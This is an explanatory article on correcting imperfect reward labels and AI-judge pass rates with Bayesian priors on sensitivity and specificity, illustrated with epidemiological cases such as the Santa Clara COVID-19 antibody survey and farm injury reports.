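# Correcting uncertain reward labels with Bayesian priors on sensitivity and specificity

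## Imperfect tests, imperfect labels and priors on their error rates

A reward label is a yes-or-no or better-or-worse verdict on an AI model's output. Developers use these labels to train models, by reinforcing outputs that get good verdicts, and to score finished models, by counting the good verdicts. The labels come from human raters, from programs that compare answers with a key, and increasingly from judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. All of these sources make mistakes, and checking a few hundred labels against trusted answers usually gives developers only a rough estimate of how often.

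Epidemiologists faced this problem long before AI developers did. A blood test misses some infected people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are infected. In *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*, Evans, Guttman and colleagues credit Bross with showing in 1954 that proportions from a fallible classifier are generally biased.

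The Bayesian approach treats the true status of each case as hidden. The analyst expresses what she knows about the test's error rates as a probability distribution, the prior. Combining the prior with the survey results gives the posterior, a distribution showing how plausible each value of the true infection rate now is. The same calculation works for reward labels, but whether the corrected figure is any better than the raw one depends on the assumptions behind the calculation.

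### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

The sensitivity (Se) of a yes-or-no test is the probability that a truly positive case gets a positive result, and its specificity (Sp) is the probability that a truly negative case gets a negative result. The false-negative rate is 1 − Se, and the false-positive rate is 1 − Sp. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, notes that writers often credit the definitions to a 1947 paper by Yerushalmy, though researchers were already using them early in the twentieth century.

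Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, carry these terms over to AI judges. The translation goes line by line:

| Quantity | Health survey | Reward labels |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A patient | A model's output |
| Hidden truth | The patient has the disease | The output is correct |
| π | Prevalence | True pass rate |
| p | Share of patients who test positive | Raw pass rate: share of outputs the labeller accepts |
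| Se | Chance that a sick patient tests positive | Chance that the labeller accepts a correct output |
| Sp | Chance that a healthy patient tests negative | Chance that the labeller rejects a wrong output |
| Cases with trusted true labels | Validation data | Calibration set |

Which outcome counts as positive is a convention. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) codes a failure as positive, so sensitivity in its formulas is the chance of catching a bad answer. Reversing the coding swaps sensitivity and specificity.

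Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 grades 1,000 answers, of which half are correct. The answers fall into four cells:

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | π·Se: 450 | (1 − π)(1 − Sp): 150 | p: 600 |
| Judge rejects | π(1 − Se): 50 | (1 − π)Sp: 350 | 1 − p: 400 |
| Total | π: 500 | 1 − π: 500 | 1,000 |

In *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, Youden (1950) argued that a single index of test quality is needed because the search for an unerring test produces a series of partly successful ones. His index is J = Se + Sp − 1, which equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. A perfect labeller has J = 1. A labeller with J = 0 accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones, so its verdicts carry no information. A labeller with negative J does worse than chance, and reversing its verdicts makes it useful.

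The judge in the table has J = 0.6. A judge with sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9 has the same J, as the online chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* points out for medical tests with those values. Given the same 1,000 answers, this stricter judge would accept 400 instead of 600. J measures how well a labeller separates correct answers from wrong ones, but not whether its raw score is too high or too low.

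### From the raw pass rate to the true one

The top row of the table holds every accepted answer. Some are correct answers that the judge rightly accepted and the rest are wrong answers that got through, so

p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms in π gives p = (1 − Sp) + J·π. The raw pass rate is therefore a linear function of the true pass rate, with the false-positive rate as its intercept and J as its slope. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing judges by J because of this slope. When J is 0.6, a true gap of ten points between two models shows up as a gap of six. The judge in the example has the error rates that Lee and colleagues use in their illustration. They show that its raw score is too high for models with a true pass rate below 75% and too low for models above that.

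Solving the equation for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, proposed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). With p = 0.6 and the judge's rates, it gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.5, which is correct.

Dividing by J has a price. An error in the raw pass rate comes out larger by a factor of 1/J. A small error in the assumed sensitivity shifts the result by π/J times its own size, and a small error in the assumed specificity by (1 − π)/J times, so specificity matters most when few cases are truly positive. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the approximate variance of the corrected figure when the rates themselves come from a calibration set with m₁ truly positive and m₀ truly negative cases:

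[ p(1 − p)/n + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / J²

Here n is the number of unaudited labels, meaning labels that nobody has checked. Collecting more of them shrinks the leading term only.

The paper's example shows how much the other terms can matter. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infected people and correctly gave negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the prevalence estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the single false positive among the 32 had tested negative, the estimated specificity would have been 100% and the corrected prevalence 5.7%.

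The estimator can also return impossible values. *Misclassification errors in prevalence estimation* (Speybroeck, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity that comes back positive for only 5% of a population. Such a test should flag about 10% of people even if nobody is infected, so the formula gives a prevalence of roughly −7%. (The article prints −48%, which looks like an arithmetic error.) A negative estimate can occur by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it means that the assumed rates are wrong for that population, which makes it a useful check on them.

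So far the formulas concern whole sets of labels. For a single label, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an accepted answer really is correct:

Pr(correct | accepted) = π·Se / p.

In the table, that is 450/600, or 75%. The figure depends heavily on π. If the same judge grades a model that gets only 10% of its answers right, the probability falls to 0.09/0.36, or 25%. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) repeats the textbook example of a disease that 1% of people have and a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, where only 16% of positive results are true. Correct answers to hard problems can be similarly rare, so a positive verdict on one is weaker evidence than the judge's accuracy suggests.

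### Why labels alone cannot reveal the error rates

So far, we have treated Se and Sp as known. Suppose now that a developer has only the judge's verdicts. The judge accepts 60% of the answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9, but nobody has measured its specificity. If specificity is 0.7, the true pass rate is 50%. If specificity is 0.6, the estimator gives 0.2/0.5, or a true pass rate of 40%. Both cases fit the data perfectly because both imply an acceptance rate of exactly 60%. However, the probability that an accepted answer is correct is 75% in the first case and 60% in the second.

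A million verdicts would estimate the acceptance rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but would not show whether the true pass rate is 40% or 50%. Statisticians say the true pass rate is not identifiable here, because even unlimited data of this kind would not determine its value. Speybroeck and colleagues explain that there is one equation with three unknowns, π, Se and Sp.

The verdicts do limit the possible error rates. When J is positive, as Obradović notes, the positive rate must lie between 1 − Sp and Se. A judge that accepts 60% of answers must therefore have a specificity of at least 0.4 and a sensitivity of at least 0.6. If sensitivity is fixed at 0.9, the remaining specificities, from 0.4 to 1, still allow true pass rates anywhere from 0% to 67%. The developer needs information from another source to narrow this range.

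### Beta priors as imaginary calibration counts

That information is usually expressed as a Beta(a, b) distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1 and has mean a/(a + b). Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos (2000), in *Bayesian sample size determination for estimating binomial parameters*, explain that a and b can be read as counts of successes and failures from an earlier experiment. A Beta(70, 30) prior on specificity carries about as much information as watching the judge grade 100 wrong answers and reject 70 of them. Beta(7, 3) has the same mean but carries only as much information as ten answers, so it is about three times as wide. Beta(1, 1) is flat, which means it spreads probability evenly over the whole range.

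A developer with a real calibration set can use actual counts instead of imaginary ones. If she starts from Beta(1, 1) and sees the judge reject 70 of 100 wrong answers, she gets Beta(71, 31). Without a calibration set, she has to decide how many observed answers her opinion should count as. An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, shows that such choices can substantially change a published result.

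In the full model, the number of accepted answers follows a binomial distribution with probability p, the equation above relates p to π, Se and Sp, and each of those last three has a prior. Rahme and colleagues describe a roughly brute-force method for computing the posterior. It draws thousands of triples (π, Se, Sp) from the priors, weights each triple by the probability it gives to the observed number of accepted answers, and estimates the posterior for π from the weighted draws. No triple contains a negative π, so the corrected estimate cannot be negative.

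In the judge example, with sensitivity held at 0.9, the triples that keep high weight lie along a curve. It passes through the point where specificity is 0.6 and π is 40%, and the point where specificity is 0.7 and π is 50%. More labels make the curve thinner but not shorter. *Bayesian Inference for Population Attributable Measures from Under-identified Models* (2021) describes the same behavior for a test for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection. The posterior settles on a ridge instead of a point, and the distribution that remains after infinite data is called the limiting posterior distribution. The prior determines how probability is spread along the ridge.

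With a Beta(71, 31) prior on specificity, a flat prior on π, and an unlimited supply of labels of which exactly 60% are positive, the 95% interval for the true pass rate still runs from about 40% to 56%. If the developer had audited 1,000 wrong answers and seen 700 rejections, the interval would run from about 47% to 52%. Lee and colleagues also find, without using priors, that once the test set is large enough, the width of the confidence interval depends only on the size of the calibration set.

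This widening also occurs in calculations for a real survey. Rahme and colleagues planned a study of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in pregnant women in Quebec. Earlier work with the same test kit had found 65 positives among 68 infected women and none among 22 uninfected women. If 100 of 384 women tested positive, an analyst who treated the sensitivity and specificity from that earlier work as exact would report a prevalence of 27%, with an interval from 23% to 32%. Beta priors built from the same counts give 25%, with an interval from 13% to 31%. Nearly all of the extra width is on the low side, because 22 negative results are too few to rule out a modest false-positive rate.

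A small change in the priors also determined whether the planned study could reach its target, an interval ten points wide that contains the truth 95% of the time on average. With priors of Beta(65.1, 3.1) for sensitivity and Beta(22.1, 0.1) for specificity, about 580 women were enough. Priors of Beta(66, 4) and Beta(23, 1), which add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each set of counts, are at least as reasonable. With those priors, 2,000 women were too few.

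Uncertainty about a test's error rates can do more harm than the errors themselves. In a simulation for a rare condition, Rahme and colleagues fixed the sample size so that a test with sensitivity and specificity both known to be exactly 0.9 gave 95% coverage. When they replaced it with a test whose rates were known only to lie between 0.9 and 1, coverage fell to 62%, even though the second test was more accurate on average. Similarly, a new, more accurate judge with no calibration set may give a less certain pass rate than an old one whose error rates are well measured.

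Analysts disagree about whether the priors on Se and Sp should be independent. Most use independent Beta priors. Singpurwalla, Arnold and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis*, object that a test that catches more cases usually raises more false alarms, so they build priors with a negative correlation between the two rates. Rahme and colleagues defend independence for a test with a fixed cut-off, arguing that knowledge of the two rates usually comes from separate groups of known positives and known negatives. Independence seems reasonable for one judge with one prompt and its own calibration counts, but it is harder to defend when the prior pools judges of differing strictness.

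A Bayesian model keeps the prevalence estimate between 0 and 1, so it can also hide the warning that a negative estimate would give. Speybroeck and colleagues ran one on the case that had produced a negative prevalence, with 25 positives among 500 people and specificity fixed at 90%. The posterior mean was 0.48%, with an interval from 0.01% to 1.73%. At that specificity, a healthy population should have produced about 50 positives, yet the result looks like a precise finding of almost no disease. When they let specificity range from 85% to 95%, the interval widened to between 0.03% and 3.07%, and a specificity of 95% can account for the data. It therefore makes sense to compute the Rogan-Gladen estimate as well, and to distrust the priors if it falls far outside 0 to 1.

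### Correcting inside the model

Internal correction leaves the recorded labels unchanged and allows for labelling errors within the fitted model, which treats the true label as an unknown. For instance, to estimate how the probability of infection, π(x), depends on a person's characteristics x, an analyst fits a regression to the recorded results with Se·π(x) + (1 − Sp)(1 − π(x)) in place of π(x). The estimated effects then refer to true infection. *Bias in logistic regression due to imperfect diagnostic test results* applies Bayesian models of this kind to malaria surveys and reports that malaria epidemiologists seldom make any such adjustment.

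The same idea can combine audited and unaudited labels in one model. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the likelihood for AI judges. An accepted answer contributes π·Se if a human has confirmed it is correct, (1 − π)(1 − Sp) if a human has found it wrong, and p if nobody has checked it. They maximise this likelihood, whereas a Bayesian analysis would multiply it by priors. They also study prediction-powered inference, which instead subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from its raw score, without estimating Se or Sp.

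Relabelling is a different remedy, in which the developer finds and replaces wrong labels before fitting anything. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of reward errors in reinforcement learning, cites a case in which restoring wrongly rejected answers raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46. Relabelling determines whether particular answers are correct, but someone has to check each one. Internal correction takes less work, but while it can estimate that an accepted answer is 75% likely to be correct, it can't identify which accepted answers are wrong.

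The term "internal validation data" can be confusing because "internal" describes where the calibration cases come from. Epidemiologists call validation data internal when the cases belong to the study's own sample, and external when they come from another study, such as a manufacturer's trial. An internal correction can use either kind of data. Evans and colleagues trace the internal design to Tenenbein, who proposed in 1970 classifying part of the sample with both the fallible classifier and a true one. Two of the three malaria models take their error rates from outside the study, and the third requires an internal validation set.

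### Three conditions for a trustworthy correction

An internal correction recovers the truth, with an honest interval around it, under three conditions:

1. The errors are class-conditional: the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label, and on nothing else about the case.
2. The prior has its centre near the true error rates and is wide enough to cover them.
3. The error rates stay the same where the analyst applies the correction.

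Class-conditional error is the strongest of these assumptions. It fails when the chance of a mistake also varies with exposure, topic, style or the model that wrote the answer, which epidemiologists call differential error. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 on all answers, but its specificity is 0.8 on short answers and 0.6 on long ones, so that a mixed calibration set gives 0.7. Model A writes short answers, model B writes long ones, and each is right half the time. Their raw pass rates are 55% and 65%. Correcting both with the pooled specificity gives 42% and 58%, which widens the spurious gap from 10 points to about 17. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this 1/J amplification is general when the compared models share one calibration, and that it can reverse the sign of a comparison. An analyst who knows which feature matters can fix this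 by estimating separate rates for each group, as Edwards and colleagues recommend, but analysts often don't know.

A badly placed prior can bias the estimate without any sign of it in the labels. Suppose the judge's true specificity is 0.7 but the developer's prior is Beta(600, 400), which is centred on 0.6 and carries the weight of a thousand answers. If the true pass rate is 50%, even unlimited labels give an interval of about 36% to 43%. A Beta(6, 4) prior has the same wrong centre but gives an interval from close to zero to about 60%, which contains the true rate but is so wide that it is nearly useless. Shen and colleagues describe the same trade-off for hard limits on a judge's error rates, which bias the estimate if they are too tight and add little to what the data already give if they are too loose.

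The prior's centre can be wrong even when it comes from real calibration data, because the people who supplied the "true" labels also make mistakes. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, the measured rates then describe how often the judge agrees with the human, not how often it is right. In a medical example from Obradović, a widely used COVID-19 antigen test missed 15.4% of infections when researchers took a laboratory PCR test as the truth. If the PCR test catches only 90% of infections, the antigen test's real false-negative rate in the same data was between 20% and 23.9%. Known human error rates allow an exact correction if the human and the judge err independently of each other. Obradović considers such independence generally hard to defend for medical tests that share a sample type, and it seems no safer to assume for a human and a judge, who may both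 mark the same fluent wrong answer as correct.

Error rates measured accurately in one setting may not hold in another. Speybroeck and colleagues list reasons why a diagnostic test performs differently in the field than in the manufacturer's laboratory, including other organisms that trigger the same reaction and the experience of the technicians. A judge's error rates can likewise change with a new set of questions or a new model to grade. In reinforcement learning, the answers of the policy (the model being trained) change at every step, and Gupta and Joshi find that the error rates of the checker (whatever issues the reward) shift as the policy improves. A prior built from last month's calibration set, however large, is based on last month's answers and may not fit the current ones.

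## A Santa Clara antibody survey: how much the prior decides

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, tests were scarce and nobody knew how many people had caught the virus without appearing in the official counts. Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, tried to find out for one county. On April 3 and 4, 2020, they gave a rapid antibody test to 3,330 residents recruited through Facebook advertisements. Fifty tested positive, a raw rate of 1.5%.

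The estimates in their preprint were higher. Women were overrepresented in the sample and Hispanic and Asian residents underrepresented, so the researchers weighted it to match the county by sex, ethnicity and zip code, which raised the rate to 2.8%. They then corrected for test errors under three assumptions about sensitivity and specificity, which gave point estimates of prevalence from 2.5% to 4.2%. With the uncertainty around each estimate, the range was 1.8% to 5.7%. The point estimates implied 48,000 to 81,000 infections, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and a death rate among infected people of 0.12% to 0.2%, compared with earlier estimates of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks.

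### Fifty positives and an uncertain false-positive rate

The three assumptions came from two small sets of calibration data:

| | Known negatives that tested negative | Known positives that tested positive |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 369 of 371 | 78 of 85 |
| Stanford | 30 of 30 | 25 of 37 |
| Pooled | 399 of 401 | 103 of 122 |

The 4.2% estimate uses only the Stanford samples, so it sets specificity to 100% based on 30 negative results. The pooled counts give a specificity of 99.5%, with a 95% interval from 98.3% to 99.9%.

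The dispute centred on that interval. A survey of 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 17 false positives at a specificity of 99.5% and about 50 at 98.5%, and 50 is the number of positives observed. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this point to The Stanford Daily, adding that the true rate was obviously not zero but that the data were consistent with zero.

Bendavid and colleagues warned that if specificity were below 97.9%, their estimate would fall below 1% and its lower bound would reach zero. That threshold is too low, because they applied the correction to the weighted rate of 2.8%. Among the people they tested, a specificity of 97.9% would mean about 70 false positives, more than the 50 positives they found. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) notes that the weighting turned those 50 positives into the equivalent of 94 before any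 correction for test error, and that this order of steps can understate the variance.

The published intervals were also too narrow, even if the pooled calibration data are taken as given. With those data, the preprint gives a prevalence of 2.75% and an interval from 2.0% to 3.5%, which implies a standard error of about 0.38 percentage points. But under the variance formula for the Rogan-Gladen estimator, uncertainty about specificity alone contributes 0.41 points. Gelman and Carpenter attribute the mistake to misuse of the delta method, a standard approximation for carrying errors through a formula. Even when used correctly, the method works poorly with small samples and probabilities near 0 or 1.

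Their own model treats the survey and the two calibration counts as three binomial samples:

- 50 ~ Binomial(3,330, p), where p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)
- 399 ~ Binomial(401, Sp)
- 103 ~ Binomial(122, Se)

All three unknowns, π, Se and Sp, have flat priors, so the calibration counts act as informative priors, Beta(400, 3) for specificity and Beta(104, 20) for sensitivity. The posterior again forms a ridge, which runs from specificity near 98.5% and prevalence near zero to specificity near 100% and prevalence close to 2%. The 95% interval for prevalence runs from 0 to 1.8%. It includes zero because 401 known negatives are too few to rule out the low-specificity end of the ridge. The Beta(400, 3) distribution alone gives a probability of about 6% that specificity is below 98.5%.

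The lower bound of exactly zero depends partly on the choice of interval. Gelman and Carpenter report the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior, because the posterior is concentrated near zero, the lowest possible prevalence. A central interval, which cuts off 2.5% at each end, starts at 0.1%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) reran the model in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, and even the shortest interval started at 0.09%. These differences don't change the conclusion that the data fit almost any prevalence up to about 2%.

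The conclusion does not depend on Bayesian methods either. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) compared several kinds of confidence interval using the manufacturer's 371 negative samples, and all but one of the intervals included zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) computed all combinations of π and the two error rates that fit the data, and also found the study inconclusive.

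The intervals of 0 to 1.8% and 2.5% to 4.2% are not directly comparable. The reanalysis leaves out the demographic weighting, because the individual records were not public, and the weighting accounts for much of the gap. The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), gives a comparable unweighted prevalence of 1.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.8%. This interval has the same upper limit as the reanalysis, but its lower limit is 0.7% rather than 0.

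### Letting the error rates vary between laboratories

The lower limit had risen because the Stanford team gathered more calibration data. Their second preprint, later in April, used 13 specificity studies, in which 3,308 of 3,324 known negatives tested negative, and three sensitivity studies, in which 130 of 157 known positives tested positive. Gelman's May 2020 blog post *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* puts these totals into the simple model and gets an interval of 0.7% to 1.9%, almost the same as the team's.

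Adding up the counts in this way assumes that the test has the same error rates in every laboratory. Gelman and Vehtari list the counts for each study, which make that assumption hard to believe. Four of the 13 specificity studies, with 341 samples between them, produced 11 of the 16 false positives, a rate of 3.2%. The other nine produced 5 in 2,983, or 0.17%. At the first rate, the Santa Clara survey would have had over 100 false positives, and at the second about six. The survey observed only 50 positives, which rules out the first rate but leaves a wide range of possible rates between the two. Gelman and Carpenter cite an analysis by the statistician Will Fithian, which also found that the calibration data are incompatible with one constant specificity.

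Pooling understates the uncertainty because it treats the 3,324 samples as if they were all tested at the Santa Clara site. The researchers had 13 measurements from other places and needed to predict a fourteenth. A developer makes a similar assumption when she reuses one judge's error rates for every model she scores.

A hierarchical model makes the prediction explicit. Each laboratory j has its own specificity and sensitivity, and on the log-odds scale, where a probability q becomes log(q/(1 − q)), these follow normal distributions:

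- logit(Spⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ) for specificity
- logit(Seⱼ) ~ Normal(μ′, σ′) for sensitivity

The means describe a typical laboratory, and σ and σ′ describe how much laboratories differ. The Santa Clara site is one more draw from the same distributions. If σ and σ′ are zero, the model reduces to pooling. If they are very large, the other laboratories provide almost no information about Santa Clara.

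Both σ and σ′ need priors, often called hyperpriors. Gelman and Carpenter first used half-normal distributions (bell curves cut off at zero) with a scale of 1. These priors are weak. If a typical sensitivity is 80% and σ′ is 1, about two thirds of laboratories would have a sensitivity between 60% and 92%. With these priors, the 95% interval for prevalence became 0 to 16%.

The upper limit for prevalence was 16%, even though only 1.5% of people tested positive, because the weak prior allowed the test's sensitivity to be very low. Under that prior, the interval for sensitivity at the Santa Clara site ran from 6.5% to 100%. If the test detected only one past infection in ten, a prevalence of 15% would produce 1.5% positives with no false positives.

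They then reduced the prior scale to 0.3 for both sensitivity and specificity. With σ′ at 0.3, about two thirds of laboratories would have a sensitivity between 78% and 87%, which they considered reasonable. The interval for prevalence narrowed to 0.1–2.1%. In an earlier post, Gelman had tightened only the prior on σ′, to a scale of 0.2, and got a similar result.

| Calibration data | Prior on variation between laboratories | 95% interval for prevalence |
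|---|---|---|
| First preprint | No variation | 0–1.8% |
| Second preprint | No variation | 0.7–1.9% |
| Second preprint | Scale 1 for both rates | 0–16% |
| Second preprint | Scale 1 for specificity, 0.2 for sensitivity | 0.3–2.4% |
| Second preprint | Scale 0.3 for both rates | 0.1–2.1% |

The three sensitivity studies gave very little information about how much sensitivity varies between laboratories. They detected 78 of 85, 27 of 37 and 25 of 35 known positives, or 92%, 73% and 71%. Even if each laboratory's sensitivity were known exactly, a 95% confidence interval for σ′ would run from about half the observed standard deviation to more than six times it. With 13 laboratories, as there were for specificity, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the observed value, which is why the prior on specificity mattered less. Testing more blood samples in the same three laboratories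 would barely help. The researchers needed more laboratories, or a direct measurement of sensitivity under the conditions of the survey.

The ambiguity is worse for a single test result than for the county as a whole. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* found that the predictive values in the Santa Clara survey, such as the probability that someone who tested positive had antibodies, covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

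### What a 95% posterior interval promises

Three defensible-looking priors give upper limits of 2.1%, 2.4% and 16%, which raises the question of what "95%" means for any of these intervals. In *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, Gustafson and Greenland (2009) consider a research group that carries out a long series of studies, with true values that vary between studies according to some distribution. If the group's prior matches that distribution, its 95% posterior intervals will contain the true value in 95% of the studies, even when the model is not identifiable.

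The 95% coverage guarantee holds on average over studies whose true values follow the prior. For a particular combination of true error rates, coverage may be higher or lower. If the prior differs from the real distribution, even the average may not be 95%. Simulation can estimate how far coverage falls.

One of their simulations models a case-control study comparing how common an exposure is among 500 people with a disease and 500 without it. The errors are in the exposure records, whereas in the Santa Clara problem they affect the outcome, so the exact percentages do not carry over. In each of 10,000 simulated studies, the true sensitivity and specificity of the exposure records came from a Beta(18, 4) distribution, which peaks at 0.85. The target was the log odds ratio, a measure of how strongly exposure and disease are associated.

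| Treatment of sensitivity and specificity | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the errors | 44% | 0.60 |
| Fix both rates at 0.85 | 81% | 2.20 |
| Prior equal to the true distribution | 95% | 2.02 |
| Right peak, prior too wide | 95% | 2.12 |
| Right peak, prior too narrow | 94% | 1.94 |
| Peak too low (0.75), prior too narrow | 95% | 2.32 |
| Peak too high (above 0.9), prior too narrow | 87% | 1.56 |

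Across the five priors, coverage stayed between 87% and 95%. Only the optimistic prior did noticeably worse than the others, because an analyst who thinks the records are more accurate than they are corrects too little and reports an interval that is too short. Fixing the rates at their most likely value did worse than any of the priors, and in about a fifth of the simulated studies it gave no answer because the observed exposure rates were impossible under the fixed values.

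These results are encouraging, but they depend on the observed positive rates limiting the possible values of Se and Sp in this example, which lets the data partly correct for a bad prior. The data cannot do this in Gustafson and Greenland's simulation of survey non-response, where the unknown is how much non-respondents differ from respondents. The prior allowed differences from −2 to 2 on the log-odds scale. Coverage was 95% when the real differences followed that prior, 80% when they ranged from −3 to 3, and 71% when the real difference was always 2, at the edge of the prior.

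The Santa Clara survey partly resembles both situations. Its positive rate of 1.5% usefully restricts specificity, which can hardly be below 98.5%, but implies only that sensitivity is above 1.5%, which excludes no value anyone had considered. The upper limit for prevalence therefore depends on a prior on sensitivity that the survey can barely correct, and the second simulation is probably the better guide to what happens if that prior is wrong.

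Earlier studies can help correct a hierarchical prior. In a simple example from the same paper, a prior centred three standard deviations from the truth gave coverage below 80% with no earlier studies, and coverage rose quickly towards 95% as studies accumulated. But the example assumes that the variation between studies is known, and three sensitivity studies are too few to establish it.

### Telling an estimate from a restated prior

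Gelman and Carpenter argue that any reasonable analysis of these data depends on outside assumptions about the test. Pooling the laboratories amounts to a prior that sets σ and σ′ to exactly zero. This is a far stronger assumption than a scale of 0.3, but analysts who pool seldom state it. Someone who estimates σ′ from the three studies without a prior still has to deal with the uncertainty in that estimate, and will end up needing some outside limit on σ′. Critics can dispute an explicit prior, and a reader who thinks that sensitivity varies more than the 0.3 scale suggests can change one number and run the model again.

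Pugh, Levin and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *A hierarchical Bayesian model for estimating age-specific COVID-19 infection fatality rates*, which combines antibody surveys from 26 places in developing countries. They used informative priors because small calibration samples provide only weak information about sensitivity and specificity. They also assumed that a given test has the same error rates everywhere, but the 13 Santa Clara specificity studies, all of one test kit, give reason to doubt that.

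The objection to informative priors is that they may largely determine the answer. The same data and model gave an upper limit of 16% or 2.1%, depending only on what the analysts believed about laboratories. The 2.1% therefore largely reflects beliefs about antibody tests that Gelman and Carpenter could have stated before anyone in Santa Clara gave blood. They also chose the scale of 0.3 after seeing the 16%. They openly say that the implausible result made them realise they had left out something they knew. That seems a fair defence here, since the missing knowledge concerned the test and was available beforehand. But an analyst could use the same procedure to tighten priors until the prevalence looked right, and Gustafson and Greenland list revising models after seeing results among the problems that still need research.

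A prior-sensitivity plot shows how far the objection applies. Gelman and Carpenter refitted the model over a grid of scales for the two hyperpriors, from 0.01 (almost no variation between laboratories) to 1. Each of the five panels fixes the scale for sensitivity at one value and plots the scale for specificity on the horizontal axis. Three lines show the median prevalence and the two ends of its 90% interval. The more steeply a line climbs, the more that estimate depends on the prior for specificity.

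In this plot the median barely changes. The lower limit is also fairly stable, unless the scale for specificity is so small that it forces the laboratories to have nearly identical specificities. The upper limit is hardly constrained once the scale for sensitivity goes much above 0.5. The survey is therefore compatible with a prevalence close to zero under any prior that allows specificity to vary a little, and the upper limit is only as credible as the argument that sensitivity does not vary much.

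Drawing such a grid for every prior would be laborious in a model with many of them. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) proposes a quicker check. It raises the prior or the likelihood to a power slightly above or below 1, which makes it a little stronger or weaker, and measures how far the posterior moves. Gelman and Vehtari applied this check to the hierarchical model with the weak priors. The prevalence estimate was about eight times as sensitive to the prior as to the survey data (0.102 against 0.012), and the software flagged a potentially strong prior and weak likelihood. Their code rescaled only the priors on the average error rates, which the original paper had described as suitably broad, so the estimate depended on those priors as well as on the prior for variation between laboratories.

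Neither method can rule out every problem with a model, since each tests only the changes that the analyst thought to make. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) applied Gelman and Carpenter's approach to 4,799 blood samples from Melbourne, of which 77 tested positive. The calibration data were better than in Santa Clara, with 797 of 800 known negatives testing negative. Yet the estimated prevalence kept falling as they added adjustments for postcode, age and other characteristics. They traced this to the weak priors on the regression coefficients, which together became a strong prior as the model grew. This pulled the estimates for the demographic groups towards each other, which changed the estimated specificity and in turn lowered the estimated prevalence. A plot that varied only the priors on the error rates could have missed this. They detected the problem by using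 the fitted model to predict the positive rate in the sample itself, which it should have reproduced but underestimated.

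## Farm injury reports: when adjusting for misclassified outcomes made estimates worse

The Santa Clara researchers wanted to estimate a single number, the share of residents with antibodies. Many other studies use regression to estimate how a yes-or-no outcome depends on other facts about each person, such as whether people who work longer hours have more injuries. Training a reward model is similar, because the model learns from labelled answers to predict how good a new answer is from its features. If labellers wrongly accept long answers more often than short ones, the trained model will score long answers higher even when they are no more likely to be correct.

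Luan, Pan and colleagues (2005), in *Does it always help to adjust for misclassification of a binary outcome*, studied this problem with data on farm injuries. They simulated a correction that used average error rates from a real calibration set. The corrected estimate of how working hours affect injuries had about four times the bias of the uncorrected one, because false reports of injury were more common among people who worked long hours.

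### A regression with a hidden outcome

A logistic regression makes the log-odds of the true outcome a linear function of the covariates, which are the recorded features of each case:

log(πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)) = β₀ + β₁xᵢ₁ + … + βₖxᵢₖ

Here πᵢ is the probability that person i really had an injury, and each coefficient β gives the change in log-odds when its covariate rises by one unit. The analyst sees only the report yᵢ, which is 1 if the household reported an injury and 0 otherwise. A report is positive with probability

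pᵢ = Seᵢ·πᵢ + (1 − Spᵢ)(1 − πᵢ),

so the likelihood multiplies pᵢ over everyone with a reported injury and 1 − pᵢ over everyone else:

L = ∏ pᵢ^yᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ)

This is the equation for the raw pass rate, but each person now has their own π and may have their own error rates. Meyer and Mittag (2014) point out in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* that no dataset could determine all the unknowns in the general version, which has two error rates for every person in addition to the coefficients. Analysts therefore fix the rates in advance, assume they are the same for everyone, or model them as a function of the covariates.

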